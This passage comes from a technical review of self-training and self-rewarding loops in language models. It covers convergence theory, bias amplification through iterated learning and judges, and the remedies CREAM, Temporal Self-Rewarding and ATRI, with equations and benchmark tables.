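| Structure, random filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
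| Structure, task-based filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| COGS accuracy, no filter | 34% | 39% | 35% | 21% |
| COGS accuracy, task-based filter | 34% | 42% | 44% | 41% |

Without a filter, structure rose and then fell, and discarding passages at random made almost no difference. The task-based filter prevented most of the decline. Guo and colleagues measured structure after filtering, so the filter could have raised the score just by selecting well-structured passages. The COGS results are better evidence because COGS tests the model itself. Mistral's structure score followed the same pattern, and a filter from a different model family worked about as well.

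The researchers argue that the early rise supports iterated learning, since ordinary model collapse would predict only a decline. The rise could also have come from removing inconsistencies in the original text, so they repeated the experiment with text from a completely regular grammar. Structure rose only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. This small increase is weak evidence against the simpler explanation, though the benefit of the task-based filter doesn't depend on this result.

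Guo and colleagues tested verb and word forms in English, German and Turkish, but compositional structure only in English. Regular forms became more common in all three languages. On their English measure, regularity rose from 0.62 to 0.87 without a filter and to 0.71 with the task-based filter. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third round, while the much more common "went" lasted until the tenth.

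In the same runs, losses seemed to accumulate from round to round. Rhetorical questions and similar patterns lost much of their variety after about three rounds, while simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted for almost nine.

Regular verbs spread in these chains while most of the planted traits faded, even though both experiments restarted from the original model. One explanation, from iterated learning, is that each restart brings back the original model's tendencies, which may include a preference for regular verbs but not a planted superstition.

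*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) analyses idealised learners that start with the same beliefs and adopt the most probable explanation of what they see. It proves that, over enough rounds, a chain of these learners settles on an explanation that their starting beliefs favour, unless a selection step excludes it. The proof therefore doesn't imply that every planted trait will grow. Following natural and planted tendencies through the same chain would directly test whether their growth depends on the starting beliefs.

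### Whether a judge explains the difference

Copying without selection can lose rare material and drift towards a model's existing tendencies, but it has no rule that rewards one answer over another. A loop that selects answers can make a trait more or less common even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose a judge keeps 60% of answers with a particular fault and 40% of answers without it. By the odds formula for filtering, the fault would spread from 2% of answers to 3.0%, 4.4% and 6.4% over three rounds. A judge with the opposite preference would make the fault rarer.

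Selection can happen without a judge. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a dataset in which 67% of the people pictured are nurses and the rest are doctors, with no visible difference between them. A model that always chooses the more likely label calls everyone in the next batch a nurse. If that batch is as large as the original dataset, the share of nurse labels in the combined data rises to 83%. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities keeps the share at 67%. Majority voting has the same weakness as always choosing the more likely label.

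The experiments differ in both what they select and where each round begins:

| Training data | Starting model | Preference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers or documents | Original | None | Planted traits mostly held or faded |
| All documents | Previous round | None | No clear growth |
| DPO pairs | Original | Newer answers | Little growth |
| DPO pairs | Previous round | Newer answers | Reliable growth in some traits |
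| All passages | Original | None | Regular forms spread, structure eventually fell |
| Best-scoring passages | Original | Useful, consistent text | Regular forms spread less, structure held |

The most reliable amplification occurred without a judge, and the task-based judge slowed the unwanted changes, so the presence of a judge doesn't explain these differences. However, that judge was a fixed outside model, and its success is weak evidence of how a judge that changes with the generator would perform. *The Alignment Game* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that even well-intended selection can reduce variety and lock models into narrow outcomes over many rounds.

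The self-rewarding loop resembles the setup in which traits grew, because it uses DPO and continues training from the previous model. But both answers in each pair come from the current model, so a trait will grow only if the judge keeps favouring it. The loop's answers grow longer, which fits this pattern. Researchers could test whether judging errors grow in the same way by planting an error in a self-judging loop and comparing the model's own preferences with random ones.

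## What theory predicts

Most models trained on their own judgements over many rounds stop improving, and some get worse, even though several theorems seem to guarantee that a model can improve this way. Much of this conflict arises because the theorems mostly concern how confident a model becomes in its own answers, while the experiments measure how often those answers are right.

### Sharpening

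A model that trains on its own output can't learn anything about the world that it didn't already contain, but its answers can still improve. It may rate an answer highly when shown it but rarely write that answer, and training can make the answer easier to produce. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) describe this process in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and call it "sharpening".

Write $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the starting model and $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$ for the score it gives to its own answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. A sharpened model $\hat\pi$ gives the answer with the highest score, or close to it:

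$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The score could be a written grade or the result of a vote. The theorems use the simplest option, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, so the target $y^*(x)$ is the complete text to which the starting model assigns the highest probability.

A model writes one token at a time, so it can miss its most probable answer even if it always picks the most probable next token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If A has three equally likely continuations, each of those answers has a probability of 0.2. If one continuation of B has a probability of 0.9, that answer has a probability of 0.36, but the model misses it because it starts with A. Finding the most probable answer can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, but calculating the probability of a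 given answer is easy. Sharpening does the search during training so that the model doesn't have to repeat it for every prompt.

One way to sharpen a model is to draw many answers to each prompt, keep the most probable one, and fine-tune on it. This works only if the samples include the target. Huang and colleagues measure how hard that is with a coverage coefficient, averaged over prompts:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

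If the target has a probability of 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100, which is also the average number of samples it takes to see the target once. The coefficient is an average over prompts, and prompts with rare targets dominate it. If the probability is 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, the coefficient is 501.

Suppose the trained model should give the target a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples that suffices grows in proportion to

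$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi|}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose between. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$ in the same way. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this cost, but the proof assumes a model with a suitable structure and a clear margin between the best answer and the next.

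None of these results is about whether the answers are correct. Sharpening raises accuracy only if the most probable answer is right more often than a random sample. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six sets of questions. In every case, keeping the most probable of 50 answers was more accurate than sampling once, but it didn't always beat choosing the most probable token at each step. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One reason was that a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. Another was that short answers tend to be more probable, so the method favoured answers with too little reasoning.

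Huang and colleagues then trained two models on the selected answers. Compared with the original model's token-by-token choices, accuracy rose in relative terms by 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on a set of logic questions and 1.8% on GSM8K for Phi-3.5-Mini, and by 8.9% on MATH for Mistral-7B. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they trained only on combinations of model and dataset where selection had already worked well, and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

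This explains how a loop can improve once and then stop. The starting model determines the target answer, so once the trained model nearly always gives it, further training adds little. Majority voting is limited in the same way, except that a vote adds up the probabilities of all the texts that reach the same final answer.

### What repeated rounds converge to

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to many rounds. In their version the reward comes from the current model, so it changes as the model learns:

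$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

In each round the model writes pairs of answers, and a variant of DPO trains it to match the difference between their rewards. With unlimited samples, a round would produce a model with

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model near its previous version. Suppose a model has three possible answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and $\beta$ is 1. Each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The first answer rises to 66%, 87% and 98% over three rounds, while the second falls to 24%, 11% and 2%.

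The ranking of the answers never changes, so with exact training the model converges to whichever answer it favoured at the start. If that answer is right, accuracy rises from 50% to 98%. If the second-ranked answer is right, accuracy falls from 30% to 2%.

Real rounds use a limited number of samples, $n$. For this case, Fu and colleagues prove a bound on $F_T$, the share of prompts for which the final model still gives its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

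$$F_T \;\lesssim\; \frac{c^{-1/2} + q^{\,T-1}\,\kappa_0^{1/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad q = (1+\sqrt{nc})^{-1/2}$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, and $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model. The lowest probability of the top answer on any prompt in any round is $c$, and $\gamma$ is the smallest margin between the top answer and the next, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

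The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of samples halves it. The starting model affects only the second term in the numerator, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and $\kappa_0 = 50$, the numerator is 17.1 after one round, 12.1 after two, 10.6 after three and 10.2 after four. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail on a large share of prompts if the starting model's confidence in its answers is too low. They conclude that repeated rounds let a model overcome a poor start.

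Adding rounds can at most halve the bound, even though one of its terms fades exponentially. Since $c$ covers every round including the start, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the fading term is never larger than the permanent one.

The bound also becomes very weak for long answers. If the most probable answer has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, its overall probability is about 7 in 10 billion. If $\gamma\delta$ is 1 and we ignore the hidden factors, each round would need more than a billion samples before the bound fell below 100%.

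The guarantee's most important limitation is that its target comes from the final model itself. A model that answers 7 to every problem, like the collapsed models in the long voting runs, gives its top answer a probability of 1 and so fully satisfies the guarantee. It would fail the definition used by Huang and colleagues, because there the target comes from the starting model and differs from prompt to prompt. Consistent with this, training stayed stable when Shafayat and colleagues kept the original votes as permanent labels.

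The assumptions Fu and colleagues make leave out the most important kind of bias, although they describe their result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The reward is exactly the model's log-probability, so there is no separate judge that could prefer fluent mistakes and no outside standard by which the model's preferences could be wrong. They also assume that training can reach the ideal result of each update. The effect of the starting model's low confidence fades over the rounds, but the effect of which answer it favoured can last indefinitely.

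They also argue that their theory matches earlier experiments, in which performance rose quickly and then levelled off. This is weak support, because many other processes level off too. The original self-rewarding loop also used written grades instead of probabilities, and its second round helped almost as much as its first.

### A curve for the whole run

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models a generator (the solver) and a judge (the verifier) that can improve at different speeds. The solver's uncertainty, $U_s$, is the average negative log-probability of its answers, so lower is better. The verifier's uncertainty, $U_v$, is the same average for answers that the model selects from several samples. To select an answer, the model discards those it grades poorly, then keeps the remaining one with the lowest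 uncertainty per token.

The theory assumes that the gap between the two, $G = U_s - U_v$, drives all improvement:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b)$$

In these equations $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the speeds at which the solver and the verifier improve, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the constant in DPO. The constants $k$ and $b$ describe how the size of the gap affects the rate of improvement. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap alone, with the solution

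$$G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + \left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

where $G_0$ is the gap at the start. The solver therefore catches up with the verifier until the gap reaches $b/k$, and improvement stops there even if the gap isn't zero.

Suppose the solver starts at 50 and the verifier at 40, the final gap between them is 2, and the solver improves twice as fast as the verifier. If the distance to the limit halves every round, the solver goes from 50 to 42, 38, 36 and 35, and approaches 34. The verifier goes from 40 to 36, 34, 33 and 32.5, and approaches 32. A better verifier at the start would lower both limits.

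In the experiments, exponential curves fitted Phi-4-mini's uncertainty over ten rounds with an $R^2$ above 0.9 (a perfect fit is 1) for two judging methods on both GSM8K and MATH. With one of the judging methods, accuracy also rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. All these results are for the questions the model trained on.

A good fit is limited evidence for the theory, since many curves that fall and level off would fit ten rounds about as well. Fitting the first few rounds and predicting the rest would be a harder test, and the paper recommends doing this to decide how long to train. The verifier's advantage also comes partly from the selection step, which looks for answers with low uncertainty, so there would be a gap even if the judge's grades were useless.

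A comparison of three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model gives some further support. The version with the least previous training had the highest fitted rate of solver improvement, 146.3, while the version that had already been through reinforcement learning had a rate of 16.0. The theory would predict this if earlier training had closed most of the gap.

The theory also predicts that a limited amount of help from a stronger model will work about equally well at any point in the run. When the researchers supplied answers from DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on MATH was 46.3% with all the help in the first round, 46.6% with the help spread out and 45.8% with all of it in the eighth round, compared with 45.1% without help. Llama-3.2-3B scored 53.5%, 52.7% and 51.3% in the same three cases and 49.2% without help, so timing may have mattered a little for that model.

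The theory's equations only allow the judge to improve or stay the same, so they can describe a stall but not judge drift or a collapse. They also track uncertainty, which would fall to zero even in a model that always gave the same wrong answer.

### Removing noise and forgetting the signal

In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) describe a process with no judge that first improves a model and then makes it worse. They study linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The model has more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and the method uses the set with the smallest total size.

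The first model learns from labels that contain random noise. In each later round, the latest model labels a fresh set of inputs, and a new model learns from scratch on those labels. When there are fewer examples than features, the new model can recover only part of the old one, so it loses some of the noise and some of the useful signal.

The noise is spread over all the features, so each round removes a fixed share of it. The signal lasts longer if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, because nearly every new set of inputs reveals that direction clearly. Early rounds therefore remove mostly noise, but once little of it is left, further rounds mainly remove signal.

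In the simplest case, the inputs vary more in one direction than in any other, and the whole signal lies along it. Let $s$ be the variance in that direction, compared with 1 in every other, $r^2$ the strength of the signal and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the original noise. If there are $p$ features and $n$ examples, let $\tau = p/n - 1$. On average, each fit then keeps a share $\lambda = s/(s+\tau)$ of the signal. After $t$ rounds of self-training, the expected squared error is $B_t + V_t$. The first part is the error from lost signal:

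$$B_t = r^2 s\,(1-\lambda^{t+1})^2$$

The second part is random error, which comes from the original noise and from the random choice of new inputs:

$$V_t = \frac{V_{t-1}}{1+\tau} + \frac{\tau r^2}{s}\,\lambda^{2t+2}, \qquad V_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau} + \frac{\tau r^2}{s}\,\lambda^2$$

With twice as many features as examples ($\tau = 1$), $s = 25$ and $r^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, the formulas give:

| Round | Error from lost signal | Random error | Total |
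|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 1.074 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.553 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 0.793 | 0.119 | 0.911 |
| 5 | 1.099 | 0.084 | 1.183 |

The best time to stop is after round two, and by round five the model is worse than when it started. If training continued indefinitely, the model would forget everything and the error would reach 25. A more prominent signal direction allows more rounds. With $s = 100$, the lowest error is about 0.29, after round three.

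This result shows that quality can rise and then fall without a deteriorating judge, or any judge at all. But it depends on training from scratch each round. If training instead continued from the previous model's weights, that model would already fit its own labels perfectly, so further training would cause neither improvement nor forgetting.

The forgetting resembles how most planted traits faded in chains of language models that restarted from the original model each round. The comparison is only suggestive, because Wu and colleagues prove their results for linear models with random inputs and use simulated data in their experiments. The theory also gives no reason to expect the same stopping point in a language model.

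### When a round adds no fresh information

The denoising result seems to conflict with a theorem from the same month. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) proves that if a dataset $D_1$ is produced from an original dataset $D_0$ without new real-world data, then for any method of learning from $D_1$, some method of learning from $D_0$ alone does at least as well.

The proof uses averaging. Suppose someone generates the second dataset many times from the same original data and trains a model on each version. The average of those models depends only on the original data. If the loss is convex, this averaged model is guaranteed to do at least as well as the retrained models do on average.

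Retraining can improve a model without contradicting the theorem. The first regression model used its data poorly because it had fitted the noise, and self-training improved it. By the theorem, a better method could have got at least as much from the original data without self-training.

The theorem has two conditions that matter for language models. Whoever builds the averaged model must know how the second dataset depends on the first, and the loss must be convex in whatever is being averaged. The loss is generally not convex in a neural network's parameters, but it can be convex in the predicted probabilities, so one could average those instead.

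Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove a partial converse. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the new data is real, the rest comes from the previous model, and there is enough data to ignore sampling error. The new model minimises a weighted sum of its losses on the two kinds of data. The previous model already had the lowest possible loss on its own output, so the new model can reduce the sum only by doing better on real data. It therefore can't do worse on real data than the previous model.

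Sampling error changes the picture. Bakshi and Chakraborty calculate it exactly for a simple language model that estimates the probability of each next token by counting. If every round uses $n$ examples and $R_t$ is the expected squared error after round $t$, then

$$R_t = R_0 + \frac{n-1}{n}(1-\alpha)^2 R_{t-1}$$

With 100 examples and no real data ($\alpha = 0$), the error nearly doubles in the first round and eventually reaches 100 times its starting value. With 10% real data, the error levels off at about 5 times its starting value, and with 50%, at 1.33 times. The error can fall towards zero if the share of real data stays fixed and the datasets keep growing. Without real data, larger datasets can only keep the error close to its starting value.

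They also trained a small GPT-2 model on film plots. When each new model learned only from text generated by the previous one, its predictions of unseen plots got much worse. Keeping all the earlier data prevented most of the decline but didn't produce any improvement.

An answer key provides fresh information in this sense because it shows whether each answer is correct, which the model may be unable to determine. A self-judge's grades depend only on the model and random sampling, so they provide none. They can still improve the model if it has learned more than its answers show, as in the sharpening theory.

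### Why the guarantees are compatible with stalls

The theories differ in the kind of error they include and in whether the judge can change:

| Theory | Source of error | Judge | Effect of more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Too few samples | Fixed, the starting model | Not covered, the target is fixed |
| Fu and colleagues | Too few samples | Changes with the model | Confidence rises to a limit |
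| Solver-verifier gap | Not specified | Changes, but never gets worse | Uncertainty falls to a limit |
| Wu and colleagues | Noise, then lost signal | None | Error falls, then may rise |
| Bakshi and Chakraborty | Too few samples | None | Error grows without real data |

The first three theories predict that improvement will stall, because each describes a process that approaches a limit. A loop that stops improving after a few rounds is therefore consistent with them. A fall in accuracy is also consistent with them, since their guarantees would still hold if the model became confident in wrong answers.

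The lost signal in the regression theory is a systematic error, but not a judge's lasting preference for a certain kind of mistake. None of the five theories describes what happens to such a preference over repeated rounds of training. Taori and Hashimoto's limit on bias comes closer, but it disappears when people stop adding labels.

A small calculation shows what a lasting preference could do. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer the other 40%, and each round trains it perfectly with $\beta = 1$. The first judge uses the model's current log-probability as the reward. The second always scores the wrong answer 0.5 higher than the right one. The third adds the same 0.5 to the wrong answer's log-probability. The table gives the share of right answers:

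| Round | Own confidence | Fixed bias | Own confidence plus bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 69.2% | 47.6% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 35.6% | 53.0% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 25.1% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 16.9% | 26.6% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 11.0% | 7.4% |

With the first judge, the model improves as the guarantees describe. With the second, it declines steadily even though the judge never changes. Larger samples wouldn't help, because this calculation has no sampling error. With the third, the decline starts slowly and speeds up, because each round makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer and the next round's judge then rates that answer more highly.

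In the third loop, accuracy can rise instead if the model starts above about 62%, because its confidence in the right answer then outweighs the judge's bias. A model that starts at 65% would reach 92% after four rounds. The same biased judge can therefore improve a model or make it worse, depending on how often the model was right at the start.

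## Interventions that test the causes

Several causes can produce the same rise and fall in a loop's scores. Researchers can test a suspected cause by removing it and comparing the result with an otherwise identical loop. If improvement lasts longer without it, that is evidence for the suspected cause. But the change may also work for a reason its inventors didn't intend, and the control runs sometimes provide evidence of such a reason.

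Three remedies, each from a different team, have the most detailed results. CREAM addresses unreliable labels, Temporal Self-Rewarding addresses preference pairs that have become too similar, and ATRI addresses data that no longer contains anything new.

### Trusting preferences less when successive models disagree

A self-rewarding loop picks a winner and a loser even when two answers are about equally good. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that small models then learn arbitrary preferences with too much confidence, and that the resulting bias builds up over the rounds. The loop has no outside judge to reveal which preferences are doubtful, so CREAM uses the previous round's model as a second opinion.

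In each round, the current model writes five answers to a prompt. CREAM scores each answer by its gain $g(y)$, the rise in its log-probability since the start of training. It avoids written grades because models with about 7 billion parameters are poor at them, and in these experiments a loop that used them got worse from the first self-judged round. The previous model scores the same five answers, which gives two rankings. Kendall's tau compares them:

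$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Five answers make ten pairs. If the two models agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, $\tau$ is 0.6. The consistency rate $C = (\tau + 1)/2$ is then 0.8, the share of pairs on which the models agree.

The highest-ranked answer $y^+$ and the lowest-ranked answer $y^-$ become a preference pair as usual, but the loss includes the pair both ways round:

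$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^-, y^+)$$

When $C$ is 1, this is ordinary DPO, which always favours a wider gap between the two answers. Otherwise the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta(g(y^+) - g(y^-)))$, the model's implied probability that $y^+$ is better, equals $C$. A $C$ of 0.8 therefore trains the model towards 80% confidence in the preference, and a $C$ of 0.5 trains it towards no preference.

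CREAM averages the consistency rate over all prompts and uses one value of $C$ for the whole round. It therefore treats a pair that the two models rank in opposite orders the same as a pair on which they agree. When the two models disagree a lot, the method makes the model being trained less confident about every preference, not just the doubtful ones.

The experiments began with Llama models fine-tuned on about 3,400 human-written examples. These are the average accuracies of the Llama 3 model on GSM8K and four sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations:

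| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% | 79.32% | 75.55% | 68.59% |
| CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% | 83.65% | 83.08% | 82.73% |

The ordinary loop peaked after one round and then collapsed, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 78.39% to 59.29%. Few other experiments show such a clear collapse in a loop where the model judges whole answers itself. The test answers were scored against an answer key, so a biased test judge can't explain the drop. CREAM moved the peak to the third round and limited the later loss to about 1 point.

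Overfitting may contribute to the collapse, along with bad labels. Each CREAM round used about 9,600 prompts from a pool of 21,000, so the later rounds probably reused prompts. A model that trains with high confidence on the same prompts can overfit, and limiting its confidence would reduce overfitting as well as the effect of bad labels.

The controls also suggest that part of the benefit comes from gentler training. After two rounds, giving the ordinary DPO loss a quarter of its usual weight raised the score from 80.71% to 81.32%, and a penalty for moving away from the reference model raised it to 81.81%. Replacing the calculated rate with the best hand-picked value of $C$ gave 81.29%, compared with 83.37% for CREAM.

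In one set of measurements, Wang and colleagues found that the agreement between successive CREAM models was 0.73 and then 0.92. The hand-picked values included 0.7 and 0.9, which should give very similar losses, so it is puzzling that the results are 2 points apart. Chance could account for some of the difference, since the scores have no error margins.

Another set of measurements gives a rate of 0.39 for the first round. If training used that value, the reversed pair had more weight than the normal one, and the model was learning to favour the answers it had ranked lowest. Its scores still rose. The rate may be below 0.5 because of how the first comparison works. The starting model has no earlier gains to rank by, so CREAM ranks its answers by their raw probability. The current model's gains are calculated by subtracting that same log-probability, which tends to make the two rankings disagree.

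Agreement is useful only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs, and 16% of their shared preferences are wrong. Now suppose both are wrong on the same 20% of pairs, perhaps because both favor long answers, and their errors on the remaining pairs are independent. If each is still right 70% of the time overall, they agree on 83% of pairs, and 26% of their shared preferences are wrong. CREAM would train more confidently in the second case even though the labels are no more accurate.

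Each model learns from the preferences of the one before, so successive models are likely to share errors, and high agreement between them is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Wang and colleagues mention this training as a reason why the rate of agreement will rarely be close to zero. CREAM's judge ranked answers more accurately than the ordinary loop's judge, but its accuracy was still no higher than about 70%.

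### Keeping the winner and loser apart

A loop could also stall with perfectly correct labels if the two answers in each pair became too similar to learn from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that this happens because a model's worst answers improve along with its best ones. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

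where $\hat r = \beta(g(y_w) - g(y_l))$. The last bracket subtracts the change that would make the losing answer more probable from the change that would make the winning answer more probable. If the answers are nearly the same, the two changes are nearly the same and mostly cancel.

The paper proves that the size of this bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The constant can differ from pair to pair, so updates are guaranteed to shrink as the answers converge only if the constant doesn't grow. This mechanism explains a stall better than a collapse, because a model that barely changes can't get much worse.

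To measure the convergence, Wang and colleagues ran four ordinary self-rewarding rounds with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the training pairs. The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size. The gap could also shrink if the model became worse at judging its own answers, since choosing at random would give an average gap of zero however varied the answers were. But the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers also became more similar, which suggests that the answers had converged.

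Temporal Self-Rewarding restores the contrast between chosen and rejected answers in two steps. First, the current model and the starting model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one. Second, DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. The best of these replaces the chosen answer if the current model scores it higher. The procedure then discards the temporary model and trains the current model on the improved pairs.

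The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 8.73% | 13.29% | 17.00% | 17.54% | 19.92% |
| Rejected answers from the starting model | 8.73% | 14.35% | 20.96% | 24.75% | 25.73% |
| Full method | 8.73% | 20.48% | 27.94% | | |

The full method trains two models in each round, so Wang and colleagues compare two rounds of it with four rounds of the ordinary loop. With 5,000 prompts per round, the full method still uses more computation to generate answers, sampling about 210,000 in total compared with 140,000 for the ordinary loop.

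The second row of the table is a cleaner test, because it changes only where the rejected answers come from. In the first round, the current model was the starting model, so the only difference was that the rejected answer was the worst of fourteen instead of the worst of seven. This added about 1 point. The advantage grew to 4 points in the second round and 7 in the third, as the current model moved away from the starting one. This is good evidence that a lack of contrast was slowing the ordinary loop.

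This intervention doesn't show that contrast was the only limit. In the fourth round, the loop with older rejected answers gained 0.98 points on this measure, while the ordinary loop gained 2.38. On Arena-Hard, the loop with older rejected answers was still improving, from 11.4% to 13.4%, while the ordinary loop fell from 9.4% to 8.8%.

The researchers also replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, an existing judge model, using its 6- and 13-billion-parameter versions. After four ordinary rounds, the length-controlled win rates were 20.95% and 19.59%, about the same as with the self-judge. Changing the pairs therefore helped more than changing the judge, at least on this measure. In the Mistral-7B experiments by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, an outside reward model kept the loop improving. The self-judge here may have been better from the start, because it had learned from 1,871 grading examples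 checked against existing rankings, or Auto-J may have been too weak to help. On Arena-Hard, the larger Auto-J did raise the score after four rounds, to 13.8% from 8.8% with the self-judge.

Taking the winner from a newer model and the loser from the original has a possible drawback. Roe and colleagues used almost the same arrangement, without a judge, and it amplified planted traits more reliably than anything else they tried. Any habit that separates the newer model from the starting one could grow in the same way, including a habit of writing longer answers. The results for different models and judges give some reason for concern:

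| Model and judge | Ordinary loop, round 4, length-controlled | Full method, rounds 1 and 2, length-controlled | Full method, rounds 1 and 2, ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.37% | 4.79%, 3.41% | 5.71%, 8.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.92% | 20.48%, 27.94% | 19.07%, 29.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto-J 6B | 20.95% | 22.67%, 22.30% | 24.47%, 28.57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto-J 13B | 19.59% | 26.61%, 19.87% | 31.30%, 35.40% |
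| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.57% | 30.33%, 38.70% | 23.11%, 33.66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.53% | 27.85%, 34.01% | 24.78%, 35.90% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.48% | 32.11%, 30.58% | 32.05%, 35.16% |

In the second round, the ordinary win rate rose in all seven runs, but the length-controlled rate fell in four, in one of them by only 0.37 points. The method still finished ahead of the ordinary loop in all seven, though only narrowly for the smallest model and for the run with the larger Auto-J. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the method postpones the stall or replaces it with steadily longer answers.

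### Stopping when a round contains nothing new

The third suspected cause is that the loop runs out of things for the model to learn. To test this, Wang and colleagues, who ran the 15-round comparison of six methods described earlier, built a measure of how much each round's data differs from the previous round's. Their method, ATRI, adds this measure to an R-Zero loop, in which one model writes maths questions and another learns from its own majority-vote answers.

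After each round, a small language model called Pythia-160M trains briefly on that round's questions and answers. This proxy doesn't solve problems. It only learns what the text of the round looks like. The cost of a text $x$ is its average negative log-probability per token under the proxy $M_{t-1}$, which trained on the previous round:

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_k \log M_{t-1}(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

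The information gain of round $t$ is the average cost of its data minus the average cost of the previous round's data:

$$I_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

If the new round resembles the old one, the proxy predicts both equally well and the gain is zero. If the proxy matched the previous round's distribution $p_{t-1}$ exactly, the gain would be

$$I_t = \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

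where the first term measures how far the data has moved and the other two measure the change in its variety.

These terms can cancel. Suppose only the topic varies. If one round's questions are half algebra and half geometry, and the next round's are 90% algebra, the gain is zero because the proxy predicts both topics equally well. If the change is reversed, the gain is 0.88. The measure therefore responds when data becomes more varied but can miss a loss of variety, so a gain near zero may mean either that the loop is repeating itself or that its data is narrowing.

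The measure also can't distinguish useful novelty from nonsense. When the models trained by Shafayat and colleagues began writing random strings, a proxy trained on normal solutions would have predicted them very poorly, and the measure would have shown a large gain.

ATRI uses the gain in two ways. Within a round, it multiplies the training weight of each question and answer pair by the amount by which the pair's cost exceeds the previous round's average, and gives zero weight to any pair below it. Between rounds, it stops training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

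Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Qwen3-4B-Base, which averages 42.58% on seven mathematics benchmarks before training. The scores are averages of five training runs:

| | No stopping rule | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting or filtering | 50.18% | 52.49% |
| Weighting and filtering | 51.27% | 53.55% |

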